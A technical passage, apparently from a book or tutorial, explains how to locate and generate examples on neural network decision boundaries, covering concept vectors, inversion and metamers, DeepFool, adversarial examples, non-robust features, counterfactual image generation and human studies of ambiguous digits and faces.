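A patch with activations (0.3, 0.9) falls on the concept's side of the first boundary but not the second. The network hasn't changed, only what the concept is contrasted with. Kim and colleagues use this in relative vectors, which contrast one concept directly with others, such as stripes with dots and meshes.

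Even a random set of pictures will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train the vector 500 times, each time against different random pictures. For each vector, they compute the fraction of a class's pictures for which a small step along the vector raises the class logit. They keep the concept only if these fractions consistently differ from one half. They also use the vector as a target for activation maximisation. Their searches from random images produced patterns resembling knitted fabric, corgis and huskies for the corresponding concepts. To generate a boundary example, a program could instead search for an input at which the linear classifier's score is 0.

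In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (December 2024) argues that a direction should follow the boundary between two concepts more closely. A linear classifier can often be rotated far and still separate the two sets of activations almost as well, so its direction is partly arbitrary. Walker's method finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that lie close to each other across the boundary. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then finds the vector with the greatest average cosine similarity to these differences.

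Walker compared the two kinds of vector in a small network trained on handwritten digits, using each digit as a concept and a hidden layer with 64 activations. There were three main tests:

- A small step along the boundary vector from one digit to another raised the target digit's logit more than a step along the activation vector did, in almost all cases. It also lowered the original digit's logit more.
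- Adding the vector for one change of digit to the vector for the next should give roughly the vector for the whole change. This worked much more often with boundary vectors.
- In the test that turned activations for 0 into activations for 2, boundary vectors needed smaller changes. This was also true for zeros far from the boundary, so the vector did not fit only the few pairs used to construct it.

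These results support the claim that boundary vectors describe how the network separates digits. They are weaker evidence about unnamed hidden features, because each digit was also one of the network's output classes. The method also did not give people ambiguous-looking digits to inspect. When Walker searched for inputs that would produce the changed activations, the zeros that the network now classified as 2 still looked much like the original zeros. The appendix reports a test on a vision transformer using photographs, where the method found fewer pairs in later layers and so had less data for estimating the direction.

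### What a layer ignores

All these searches follow one number. A program can also try to reproduce every activation in a layer, which shows how much an input can change without the layer responding differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record a layer's activations for a photograph, start a new image from random noise, and use gradient descent to reduce the difference:

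minimise: ‖activations(x) − activations(photograph)‖² / ‖activations(photograph)‖² + λ × penalty(x)

The penalty is a simple image prior that discourages extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For the skin network, matching both hidden activations of the patch at (0.2, 0.4) recovers that patch, because each value of h1 or h2 corresponds to only one value of its input. The hidden layer represents roughness and asymmetry separately, but the logit combines them, so matching only the logit would also allow (0.4, 0.2) and infinitely many other patches.

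In a version of AlexNet, several layers kept enough information to recover a photograph accurately. Reconstructions from later layers varied more. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five visibly different reconstructions of one picture from its 1,000 logits, and all five gave nearly the same logits when fed to the network. This resembles the test Dix proposed for hidden layers, except that the program searches for changes that preserve the activations instead of trying changes one by one.

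*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used such matches to test whether networks ignore the same things as people. It calls the matched inputs metamers, after physically different colours that look identical to people. The researchers started each search from noise and accepted a result only if its activations were far closer to the original's than those of two randomly paired examples are to each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the original. In a network where each stage receives only the previous stage's output, a match at one stage guarantees a match at every later stage, but earlier stages can still differ.

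In two experiments, 22 and 21 people sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell as the matched stage got later, and was close to chance at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. Twenty people had the same difficulty with sounds from two speech networks. The activation matches were generally good, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the result. Changes to training only partly solved the problem. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, notes that adversarial training had helped the most.

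Some of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated images that matched the late activations of several networks at once. These were recognisable, while images matched to a single network were not. An image that has to match every network can't differ from the original in ways that only one of them ignores.

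A matched image is also only one of many possible matches, and it may not be an extreme one. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search. At every depth it tested, the metamers were much closer to the original photograph. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far more often than the metamers, even though the gradient-free images were further from the original.

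## Finding the nearest point on a decision boundary

A classifier's boundary between classes a and b is the set of inputs where the logits z_a and z_b are equal and no other logit is higher. The classifier itself determines this boundary, whereas someone has to choose the threshold for a hidden feature. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary is the length of the smallest change that alters the input's class.

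### The straight-line step

With two classes and one logit z, the boundary is where z = 0. Close to an input x, the gradient g predicts the effect of a change d:

z(x + d) ≈ z(x) + g·d

Here g·d multiplies each derivative by the corresponding change and adds up the results. We want the shortest d that brings the right-hand side to 0. Any part of d at right angles to g adds length without affecting the prediction, so the shortest d lies along the gradient:

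d = −z × g / ‖g‖²

The denominator is the sum of the squared derivatives. The length of this step, |z| / ‖g‖, is an estimate of the distance to the boundary.

At the patch (0.2, 0.4) in the skin network, z is −1.10 and the gradient is (2.13, 2.88), so ‖g‖² is 12.87. The step is (0.183, 0.247), which leads to (0.383, 0.647). The probability of "irregular" there is 0.521, slightly past the boundary. The formula assumes a constant slope, but sigmoids get steeper towards their middle, so z rises by 1.18 instead of 1.10.

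Applying the formula again at the new patch gives a small step back to (0.368, 0.632), where the probability is 0.500. Repeatedly halving the interval between the original patch and the new one also works, because they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The program tests the patch midway between them, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. Ten halvings reduce an interval 0.307 long to 0.0003.

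Neither correction finds the nearest boundary point exactly. For this network, the boundary is the straight line x1 + x2 = 1, so the nearest point to the original patch is (0.4, 0.6), at a distance of 0.283. The repeated step ends 0.286 from the original patch because the gradient there isn't perpendicular to the line.

The error can be much larger when the search starts further from the boundary. At (0, 0) both sigmoids are fairly flat, so the formula overestimates the distance and puts the next point at (0.907, 0.907), almost at the opposite corner. Repeating the step gives 0.295, then 0.524, then 0.500 for both features. A program that stopped at the first change of class would report a distance of 1.28 instead of 0.71.

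### Several classes

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an algorithm on this step and extended it to any number of classes. For each rival class k, the program computes how far its logit is behind the current class's logit, and the difference between the two gradients:

gap_k = z_current − z_k

w_k = gradient of z_k − gradient of z_current

It then moves towards the class with the smallest gap_k / ‖w_k‖:

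d = gap_k × w_k / ‖w_k‖²

The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "fox", and the differences between the gradient for "cat" and the gradients for "dog" and "fox" have lengths 2 and 10. Dividing each logit gap by the corresponding length gives estimated distances of 1/2 = 0.5 to the "dog" boundary and 3/10 = 0.3 to the "fox" boundary, so the program moves towards "fox".

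DeepFool repeats the step until the class changes, then makes the total change 2% larger, because the steps can otherwise end on the boundary without crossing it. Someone who wants a boundary example can leave out the extra 2%. On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool needed fewer than three steps. The average change was 0.27% of the image's norm for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. A cruder method, which takes one step using only the signs of the derivatives, needed changes more than ten times as large. DeepFool's results are only upper limits on the true distance, because taking the best step for the current image each time doesn't guarantee the shortest total change.

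### Other routes to the boundary

A program can instead put both aims, a tie and a short move, into one objective:

minimise: c × (z_a − z_b)² + ‖x − start‖²

In the skin network, the logit for "regular" is 0, so the first term is c × z². With c = 1, the search from (0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.387, 0.590), just short of the boundary, where the probability is 0.484. With c = 100, it ends at the nearest boundary point, (0.400, 0.600) to three decimals. The objective includes only two classes, so in a network with more classes the program also has to check that no other class has a higher logit than these two.

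Interpolation can find a point on the boundary without gradients. Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks Based on the Complexity of Decision Boundary*, take one training example from each of two classes and search the straight line between them, which must cross the boundary if there are only two classes. Testing points at intervals of 1/256 of the line's length takes about 256 runs of the network, while repeatedly halving the segment that contains the crossing takes about 8.

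| Route from (0.2, 0.4) | End point | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| One straight-line step | (0.383, 0.647) | 0.307 |
| Two straight-line steps | (0.368, 0.632) | 0.286 |
| One step, then halving | (0.370, 0.630) | 0.286 |
| Squared difference, c = 100 | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.283 |
| Interpolation towards (0.75, 0.75) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.290 |

Interpolation works well here because the patches have only two features. But the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and Guan and Loew's boundary examples for a cat-and-dog classifier look like mixed photographs of both animals. They used such points to measure how complicated a boundary is. Among three cat-and-dog networks, the one with the simplest boundary had the highest test accuracy (73.0%, against 62.6% and 58.3%), but the three also differed greatly in design.

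### DeepDIG

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted boundary examples that also look like real data. Their procedure, DeepDIG, uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. To find the boundary between "1" and "2", the program

1. trains an autoencoder to copy images of 1s as closely as possible while making the classifier answer "2"
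2. trains a second autoencoder to copy those outputs while making the classifier answer "1" again
3. halves the interval between each pair of outputs until the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

The third step fails if a midpoint falls in some other class. Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with halving between random pairs of training images, and between images paired because they had similar activations in the last hidden layer. They tested two networks on each of three collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). These are the success rates for the first and last collections, with the pairs "1" and "2" and "automobile" and "bird":

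| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

The difference arises because both ends of a DeepDIG pair are already close to the boundary, so the line between them is short and less likely to pass through a third class.

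Karimi and colleagues then drew lines between boundary examples and counted how often the class changed along them. It changed about twice as often in the convolutional MNIST network as in the fully connected one (0.037 changes per point tested, against 0.018), although their accuracies were similar. In the convolutional network, 0 had its most complicated boundary with 9 and its simplest with 5. The researchers suggest that the boundary with 9 is complicated because both digits contain a circle. They propose that engineers use these measurements to find the pairs of classes that need more training data.

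DeepDIG's images are less useful to someone who wants to see what separates a 1 from a 2, because a 1 on the boundary with 2 still looks like a 1. Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that the images closely resembled real digits. Halving between random pairs of images gave pictures that were visibly ambiguous but unlike any real photograph, such as trousers laid over a pullover.

### Boundary queries for training

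For some uses, a boundary example doesn't have to look ambiguous to people. *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 1991) starts with a network that has learned only part of a two-class task. It uses an inversion algorithm to generate inputs on the network's decision boundary, defined as those that give an output of one half. In query-based learning, the program chooses inputs and requests their correct labels. An input on the boundary is a good choice because the network's output favors neither class, so either label will move the boundary.

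This works well if a simulation or a laboratory test supplies the labels. If a person labels pictures instead, the pictures have to be recognizable. Baum and Lang studied a related search, which starts from a positive and a negative example and finds a hidden unit whose flat boundary passes between them. They asked whether repeating this search on many pairs would recover all of a network's hidden units.

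### Why random changes miss a boundary that is close

Dix's perturbation test can also find the boundary without gradients if, after a random change alters the class, the program repeatedly halves the interval between the original and changed inputs. In the skin network, a quarter of random changes of length 0.4 move the patch at (0.2, 0.4) across the boundary.

A random change to a photograph almost never affects the logit as much as a change of the same length chosen using the gradient. Moving each of the earlier photograph's 120,000 numbers by 0.01, in whichever direction raised the logit, increased it by 12. A random change of the same total length typically shifts the logit by about 0.035, because most of its effects cancel out. To shift the logit by 12, random noise would have to change the numbers by more than their whole range.

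In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured this gap on handwritten digits. An optimiser found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. In another comparison, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but half the answers were still correct.

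By Dix's test, most of these digits would be central examples, but each also has a boundary very close by.

### A boundary nobody can see

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a photograph a chosen label. They minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the network's error on that label, while keeping every pixel in its normal range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. In one set of AlexNet examples, the network classified all the altered photographs as ostriches. The average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel.

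They called the results adversarial examples. An adversarial example lies just past the boundary, but repeatedly halving the interval between it and the original photograph gives a point on the boundary that looks the same as both.

For ordinary image networks, this undermines showing people the nearest boundary case. The point really is on the boundary, but someone shown a photograph of a bus on the boundary with "ostrich" learns nothing about how the network tells the two apart. The skin network doesn't have this problem, because the only ways to cross its boundary are to make the patch rougher or more lopsided, and a doctor can see both changes.

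Szegedy and colleagues gave the altered digits to other networks, and some of them made errors too, even ones trained on entirely different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to such changes, so depth can't be the whole cause.

### Directions that the data never tests

One explanation is that the step mostly follows directions in which real images do not vary. Suppose the skin network has a third input, x3, that is exactly 0.5 in every training photograph, and adds 30 × (x3 − 0.5) to the logit. This term is always 0 in training, so the derivative for its weight is also 0, and the weight keeps its starting value. From (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), the straight-line step now leads to (0.203, 0.403, 0.536). Roughness and asymmetry hardly change because the network is far more sensitive to x3, even though x3 carried no information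 in training.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a version of this account based on dimensions. It considers the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, and estimates the number of independent directions in which the set extends. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly all of the space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. CLIP gave similar results, even with gibberish in place of the class description.

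Across 18 networks, those more robust to adversarial changes had lower-dimensional sets. Only the most robust networks produced any samples that people could recognise, and they produced just a few, in their lowest-dimensional classes.

The high measured dimension may partly result from the boundary being close, instead of explaining why it is close. To sample each set, the program started from random noise and climbed the gradient until the probability reached 0.9. The noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a short climb is enough, the end points will also vary in nearly all of them.

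### Patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the invisible changes often alter something that does predict the class. In the skin example, x3 might average 0.52 in irregular patches and 0.48 in regular ones. People wouldn't notice the difference, but using it would help the network classify patches correctly. The nearest boundary point would lie in much the same direction as before, so you can't tell which account is true by looking at the boundary example.

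"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary makes the small change to each input that most weakens the correlation. Useful features that aren't robust are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

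To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they picked a new class at random, made a small adversarial change that caused an ordinary network to predict that class, and stored the changed image under the new label. A picture of a dog with an invisible change might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. If the changes were only quirks of the first network, the second should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

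| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is evidence against the possibility that the network learned from visible features of the new class, which an adversarial change might slightly strengthen. In the third version, every dog might be labeled "cat", for example, so the visible features reliably indicate the wrong class. A network that relied on them would call normal dogs cats and score below chance, but accuracy was still far above chance.

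*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. On the tissue slides, ordinary training gave 88.6% and adversarial training 76.1%, but on blurred or otherwise degraded test images, ordinary training averaged 24.9% and adversarial training 45.8%. The hidden patterns therefore help a network on images like those it learned from, but may fail on images from a different scanner. The images were only 32 pixels square, so these figures may not hold for full-size scans.

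Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite examples, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that fool one network but are useless for training another. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns should be called features at all, noting that they come from networks trained on labelled data. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), work from 2023 argues that the patterns are shortcuts that help only under this kind of training. Even if that is right, they would still help explain the boundaries of ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels.

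Both accounts can be true of the same network, but they have different consequences for adding a prior to the boundary search. A prior helps if it steers the search away from directions in which real images never vary, but if the nearest boundary follows a predictive pattern that people can't see, the prior removes part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues make this criticism of priors in general, and conclude that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on such patterns.

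## Generating boundary cases that people can see

In an ordinary image network, the boundary point nearest to a photograph usually looks identical to it. A program that searches only among realistic images can find boundary cases that look ambiguous to people, but these cover only the part of the boundary that runs through realistic images.

In the skin network with a third input, x3, that input was 0.5 in every training photograph, and the unrestricted step from (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) changed almost only x3. Suppose a generator trained on the same photographs turns a code of two numbers, (c1, c2), into the patch (c1, c2, 0.5). A search over its codes can't change x3, so it ends at (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). A doctor can see that this patch is rougher and more lopsided than the original.

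### Searching a generator's codes

The program first needs a code that rebuilds the original photograph. It can get one from an encoder, a network that turns images into codes, or it can search for one. It then changes the code to

minimise: loss(network(G(code)), target) + λ × distance(G(code), G(original code))

where G is the generator. The first term is small when the network gives the target answer, and the second is small when the new image stays close to the old one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, give this as the general objective for methods that optimise codes. Both images in the distance term come from the generator, so small errors in rebuilding the photograph don't count as changes. If λ is too large, the search stops before it reaches the boundary. If λ is too small, the image may change in ways that have nothing to do with the classification.

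The target determines where the search stops. For a counterfactual image, which is an edited version that the network assigns to another class, the target is that class. For a boundary example between classes a and b, the target is a probability of 0.5 for each, and a suitable loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −½ log p(a) − ½ log p(b)

This is 0.69 when the two probabilities are 0.5 each and 1.20 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. It is 0.92 when they are 0.4 each and other classes share the rest, so it also penalizes ties that involve a third class.

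Cross-entropy still has a large gradient with respect to the logit when the network gives one class a probability close to 1. With two classes and a target probability of 0.5, that gradient is p − 0.5, while the gradient of the squared difference (p − 0.5)² is 2(p − 0.5) × p(1 − p). If p is 0.0001, the first is about −0.5 and the second about −0.0001, so a search that uses the squared difference would hardly move. Cross-entropy doesn't help if the gradient vanishes inside the classifier or the generator.

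### Guiding a diffusion model to a tie

A program can also push a diffusion model's unfinished image towards a tie at each denoising step:

next image = usual denoising step(current image) − γ × gradient of the loss

The number γ sets the strength of the push. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 50 denoising steps and a γ of 0.1 to generate handwritten digits. Without the diffusion model, their images were very noisy. They report that earlier methods often produced images that people could not recognise and classified almost at random.

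This procedure can start from pure noise, and the resulting image can show what a doubtful digit looks like. To see what made a particular digit doubtful, a person needs an edited version of an existing digit. Wei and colleagues produce one by adding a penalty for the squared pixel difference from the original.

### The path through the boundary

A counterfactual image lies beyond the boundary. A path is a series of images from the original to the counterfactual, so it shows which features change along the way, unlike a single boundary image.

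Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, calculate the path in the activations just below the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, so the boundary between two classes is flat there. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror:

activations(k) = original activations − 2k × d × u

Here d is the signed distance to the boundary, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The path reaches the boundary at k = 0.5 and the reflection of the starting point at k = 1, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. The method doesn't need a gradient search, so flat regions can't stop it.

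In the skin network, the boundary in the activations is h1 + h2 = 1, and each pair of activations corresponds to one patch:

| k | Activations (h1, h2) | Patch (x1, x2) | Probability of "irregular" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.231, 0.401) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.249 |
| 0.25 | (0.323, 0.493) | (0.32, 0.49) | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | (0.415, 0.585) | (0.41, 0.59) | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | (0.507, 0.677) | (0.51, 0.68) | 0.634 |
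| 1 | (0.599, 0.769) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.751 |

The boundary patch differs slightly from the nearest one, (0.40, 0.60), because the shortest path in activation space isn't the shortest path in input space.

In an image network, many images can share the same activations, so Chowdhury and colleagues trained a decoder to turn activations into pictures. They rewarded it for producing images that look real and to which the classifier assigns the intended probabilities. When they also penalised differences from the original photograph, the decoder learned to add invisible noise to an almost unchanged picture. They replaced this penalty with a rule about relative distances. If the activations at a point on the path are twice as far from those of a real example of the target class as from those of the original, the image's pixels should be roughly twice as far from that example's as from the original's.

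To detect invisible noise, they blurred each finished image and checked whether the classifier still assigned it to the target class. The table shows the percentage of images assigned to that class before and after blurring. C3LT is an earlier method that uses a generator.

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial attack | 100 / 74 | 100 / 88 | 99 / 99 |
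| C3LT | 100 / 79 | 100 / 87 | 99 / 99 |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 100 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 100 / 99 | 99 / 96 | 99 / 98 |

The blur test doesn't distinguish these methods on blood cells, since even the adversarial attack passes it. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that people can see the change. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that, among the examples they show, the first image past the boundary looked adversarial for the blood cell and for two of the three items of clothing. The digits had small, visible edits to their strokes. By k = 1, well past the boundary, the images looked more like the target class and the change was easier to see.

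### Exchanging what is typical of each class

LeapFactual, proposed by Cao and colleagues, moves through a generator's codes without using the classifier's gradient. It relies on flow matching, which trains a network to give the direction a point should move at each moment, so that following these directions turns one distribution into another. Here the directions lead from random noise to the codes of a chosen class. LeapFactual follows them backwards under the original class to remove what is typical of that class, then forwards under the target class to add what is typical of the new one. Cao and colleagues call this round trip a leap.

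A simplified version for the skin network subtracts the typical regular patch, (0.25, 0.25), from the starting patch and adds the typical irregular one, (0.75, 0.75). A full step moves a patch from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.9), which is still a little more lopsided than rough. A step one-tenth as large raises each feature by 0.05. Four of these smaller steps bring the patch to the boundary at (0.4, 0.6), and a fifth moves it across to (0.45, 0.65).

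The program checks the class after every leap and needs only the classifier's output, so in principle a person could replace the classifier. Cao and colleagues tested this using CLIP instead of a person to classify faces as smiling or not. Of 1,024 faces, 70.6% reached the target class after 5 leaps and 99.3% after 20.

They also compared methods on handwritten digits, using the same generator for LeapFactual and the gradient search:

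| Method | Images in the target class | Average change in the digit's area |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over codes | 82.8% | 24.8% |
| Generator trained with the classifier's answers | 94.2% | 25.6% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| LeapFactual with extra leaps | 99.1% | 23.0% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the first result to vanishing gradients, because many searches stopped before reaching the target class. In a generator trained on all ten digits, the route to the target may be long and cross the regions of other digits.

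A classifier's learned boundary may also be in the wrong place, so an image just past it may lack the features of a real member of the new class. The extra leaps in the last row address this by continuing after the class changes, adding more features typical of the target class than they remove.

Cao and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of galaxies. A classifier trained on a fifth of the photographs was 81.1% accurate. They generated counterfactuals from these photographs, labelled each with its target class, added them all to the training data, and trained again. Accuracy fell to 79.7% with the ordinary counterfactuals and rose to 82.4% with those that had extra leaps. Training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%. Images generated close to a boundary therefore make poor training data if a program labels them. But the extra leaps make an image less useful for explaining the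 classifier, because it no longer lies where the classifier's answer changes.

### Flat regions and fragile changes of class

Realistic images can still cross a boundary for accidental reasons. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier can have small, unrepresentative bumps and dips even among realistic images, so a search that makes the smallest possible change may exploit one of them. They ask for three things from a set of counterfactual images:

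- Fidelity: the change is plausible, and the classifier responds to it strongly rather than through a local accident.
- Understandability: only a few meaningful features change. If a face is already close to the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", a definite change to the mouth is better than a faint change to many unrelated pixels.
- Sufficiency: several different images show the different changes that can alter the classification.

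The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) trains a second network that copies the classifier but has smoother gradients. It then follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model until the original classifier's prediction changes. At every step, SCE restores areas that don't need to change, and it prevents later counterfactuals from repeating earlier edits.

To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of the classifier and checked whether each successful change of class also occurred in the copy. They compared SCE with three earlier diffusion methods. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of attempts that changed the original classifier's answer, and the second is the percentage of those changes that also occurred in the copy.

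| Method | Smiling faces | Faces with a copyright tag | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99 / 98 | 34 / 56 | 3 / 100 |
| DiME | 100 / 91 | 89 / 12 | 32 / 28 |
| FastDiME | 100 / 78 | 58 / 15 | 24 / 37 |
| SCE | 81 / 93 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 96 |

The squares are artificial images that vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The classifier was supposed to learn the square's brightness but relied on the correlated brightness of the background. Even in this simple setting, earlier methods got stuck where the gradient was close to zero. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing from SCE, its success rate fell from 100% to 2%. When they removed the diffusion model instead, it fell to 48.5%, and the copy confirmed only 41.4% of the successes.

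The fidelity measure probably favours SCE, because SCE searches with one copy of the classifier and the test uses another. Smoothing can also hide behaviour that is real but local. If the classifier gives a strange answer to a narrow range of images, someone looking for its faults may want to see those images.

### Edits that come from the generator

Like any strong prior, a generator can introduce changes that the classifier doesn't need. Suppose roughness and asymmetry always rise together in the data, so a generator turns a single number c into the patch (c, c). The second skin network ignores asymmetry, but a search from (0.2, 0.2) still changes both features, ending at (0.5, 0.5).

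Undoing part of the edit shows which change mattered. When asymmetry is set back to 0.2, the second network's probability stays at 0.5, while that of the first network, which uses both features, falls to 0.31. A photograph may look unnatural when an edit is partly undone, so the result needs more caution.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for diffusion models. These models can alter a picture's background or style while the classifier's gradient is too weak to have much effect. An earlier method, DVCE, produces visible changes by also using the gradient of a robust network. When the two gradients point in very different directions, the edit mainly follows the robust network's, so the viewer learns more about that network than about the classifier.

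Luu and colleagues produce visible changes without a robust network. Their program makes a heat map of the areas that support the original class and keeps the rest of the photograph fixed by setting the gradient to zero there. As long as some of the gradient remains, a small enough step still lowers the loss, because the remaining part points less than 90 degrees away from the full gradient. Repeated steps add up to a visible change. In one example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat with longer, fluffier fur.

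However, their diffusion model also receives the target class as text. Given the text "Persian cat", it would probably add fluffy fur even without the classifier. Switching off the classifier's gradient but keeping the text would test this.

### Whether people are also unsure

Baum and Lang (1992) asked people to label boundary queries for a network learning handwritten characters. Many of the generated images contained no recognisable character, so people could not give them a useful label.

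Wei and colleagues returned to the question with a diffusion model. They thought people might also disagree about images on a network's boundary, so they generated 20,000 images of digits in two ways. Half were made with 50/50 guidance, which pushes one network's output towards equal probabilities for two digits. The other half were made with two-classifier guidance, which pushes one network's output towards the first digit and another's towards the second.

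Two-classifier guidance doesn't produce a boundary case for either network. In the earlier example with scores x and x³, the boundaries were at 0.50 and 0.79. The two networks classify a patch at 0.65 differently, but it isn't on either boundary. For two-classifier guidance, Wei and colleagues required each network to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9. For 50/50 guidance, they required the two highest probabilities to be above 0.4.

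They also used human judgments to remove shapes that were not digits. In a separate experiment, participants said whether generated images were digits, and a network learned to predict their answers. They used this network's score to guide the search and filter the results. This deals with much of Baum and Lang's problem, but it also makes the remaining images an unrepresentative sample of the networks' boundaries.

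In the main experiment, 400 people each saw 500 images online and chose a digit from 0 to 9. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who got fewer than 70% of the check images right. That left 246 participants, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images, or just under six answers per image.

For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. Random answers would match one of those digits only a fifth of the time, so the guidance clearly influenced what people saw. But the 80% includes both images that divided people between the two digits and images for which nearly everyone chose the same one, so it doesn't measure ambiguity. An ordinary 3 would count towards it if the image had been generated to lie between 3 and 7.

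People agreed or nearly agreed on about half of the images. Disagreement on the others is hard to measure with so few answers. If five people out of six choose 3 and one chooses 7, the image counts as dividing people, even though the 7 might be a careless click. Response times are better evidence of real doubt, since people took longer over images that caused more disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

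How often the images divided people depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9 divided people, compared with fewer than 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A network has a boundary between any two digits it can rate as equally likely, but there may be no natural-looking shape between them that people would find ambiguous.

Wei and colleagues then compared the networks' uncertainty with people's. They measured both by entropy, which is zero when all of a network's probability or all of people's answers fall on one digit, and higher when they are spread out. For one network, a small version of VGG, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08, so its uncertainty barely predicted which of these images would divide people. The correlation may be different for ordinary digits, because the searches had controlled how certain the networks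 were.

After the researchers fine-tuned VGG on human answers, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.74, which shows that a network can learn to predict where people will disagree. But fine-tuning changed the network, so the earlier correlation of 0.08 is the one that describes how closely the original VGG's boundary matched the human one.

People's boundaries also differ. In a second experiment with 18 participants, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a network for each person and generated images meant to make two particular people disagree. The pairs split between the two intended digits 3 percentage points more often than they had on the earlier images. When they split, each person chose the digit intended for them 12 percentage points more often. A borderline case for a network may therefore divide one group of viewers but not another.

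### Faces with mixed expressions or identities

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied 50/50 guidance to six facial expressions. They kept data from 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers on 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. For nearly 80% of the images, most answers again went to one or both of the intended expressions.

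This result is weaker than the matching figure for digits suggests. The two expressions together needed only 60% of the answers, and random choices among six options would give them a third on average. The filter also accepted an image if the network's activation for each expression was higher than for three quarters of ordinary photographs, even if one activation was much stronger than the other. Participants saw each face for only 200 milliseconds, which may itself have caused some disagreement.

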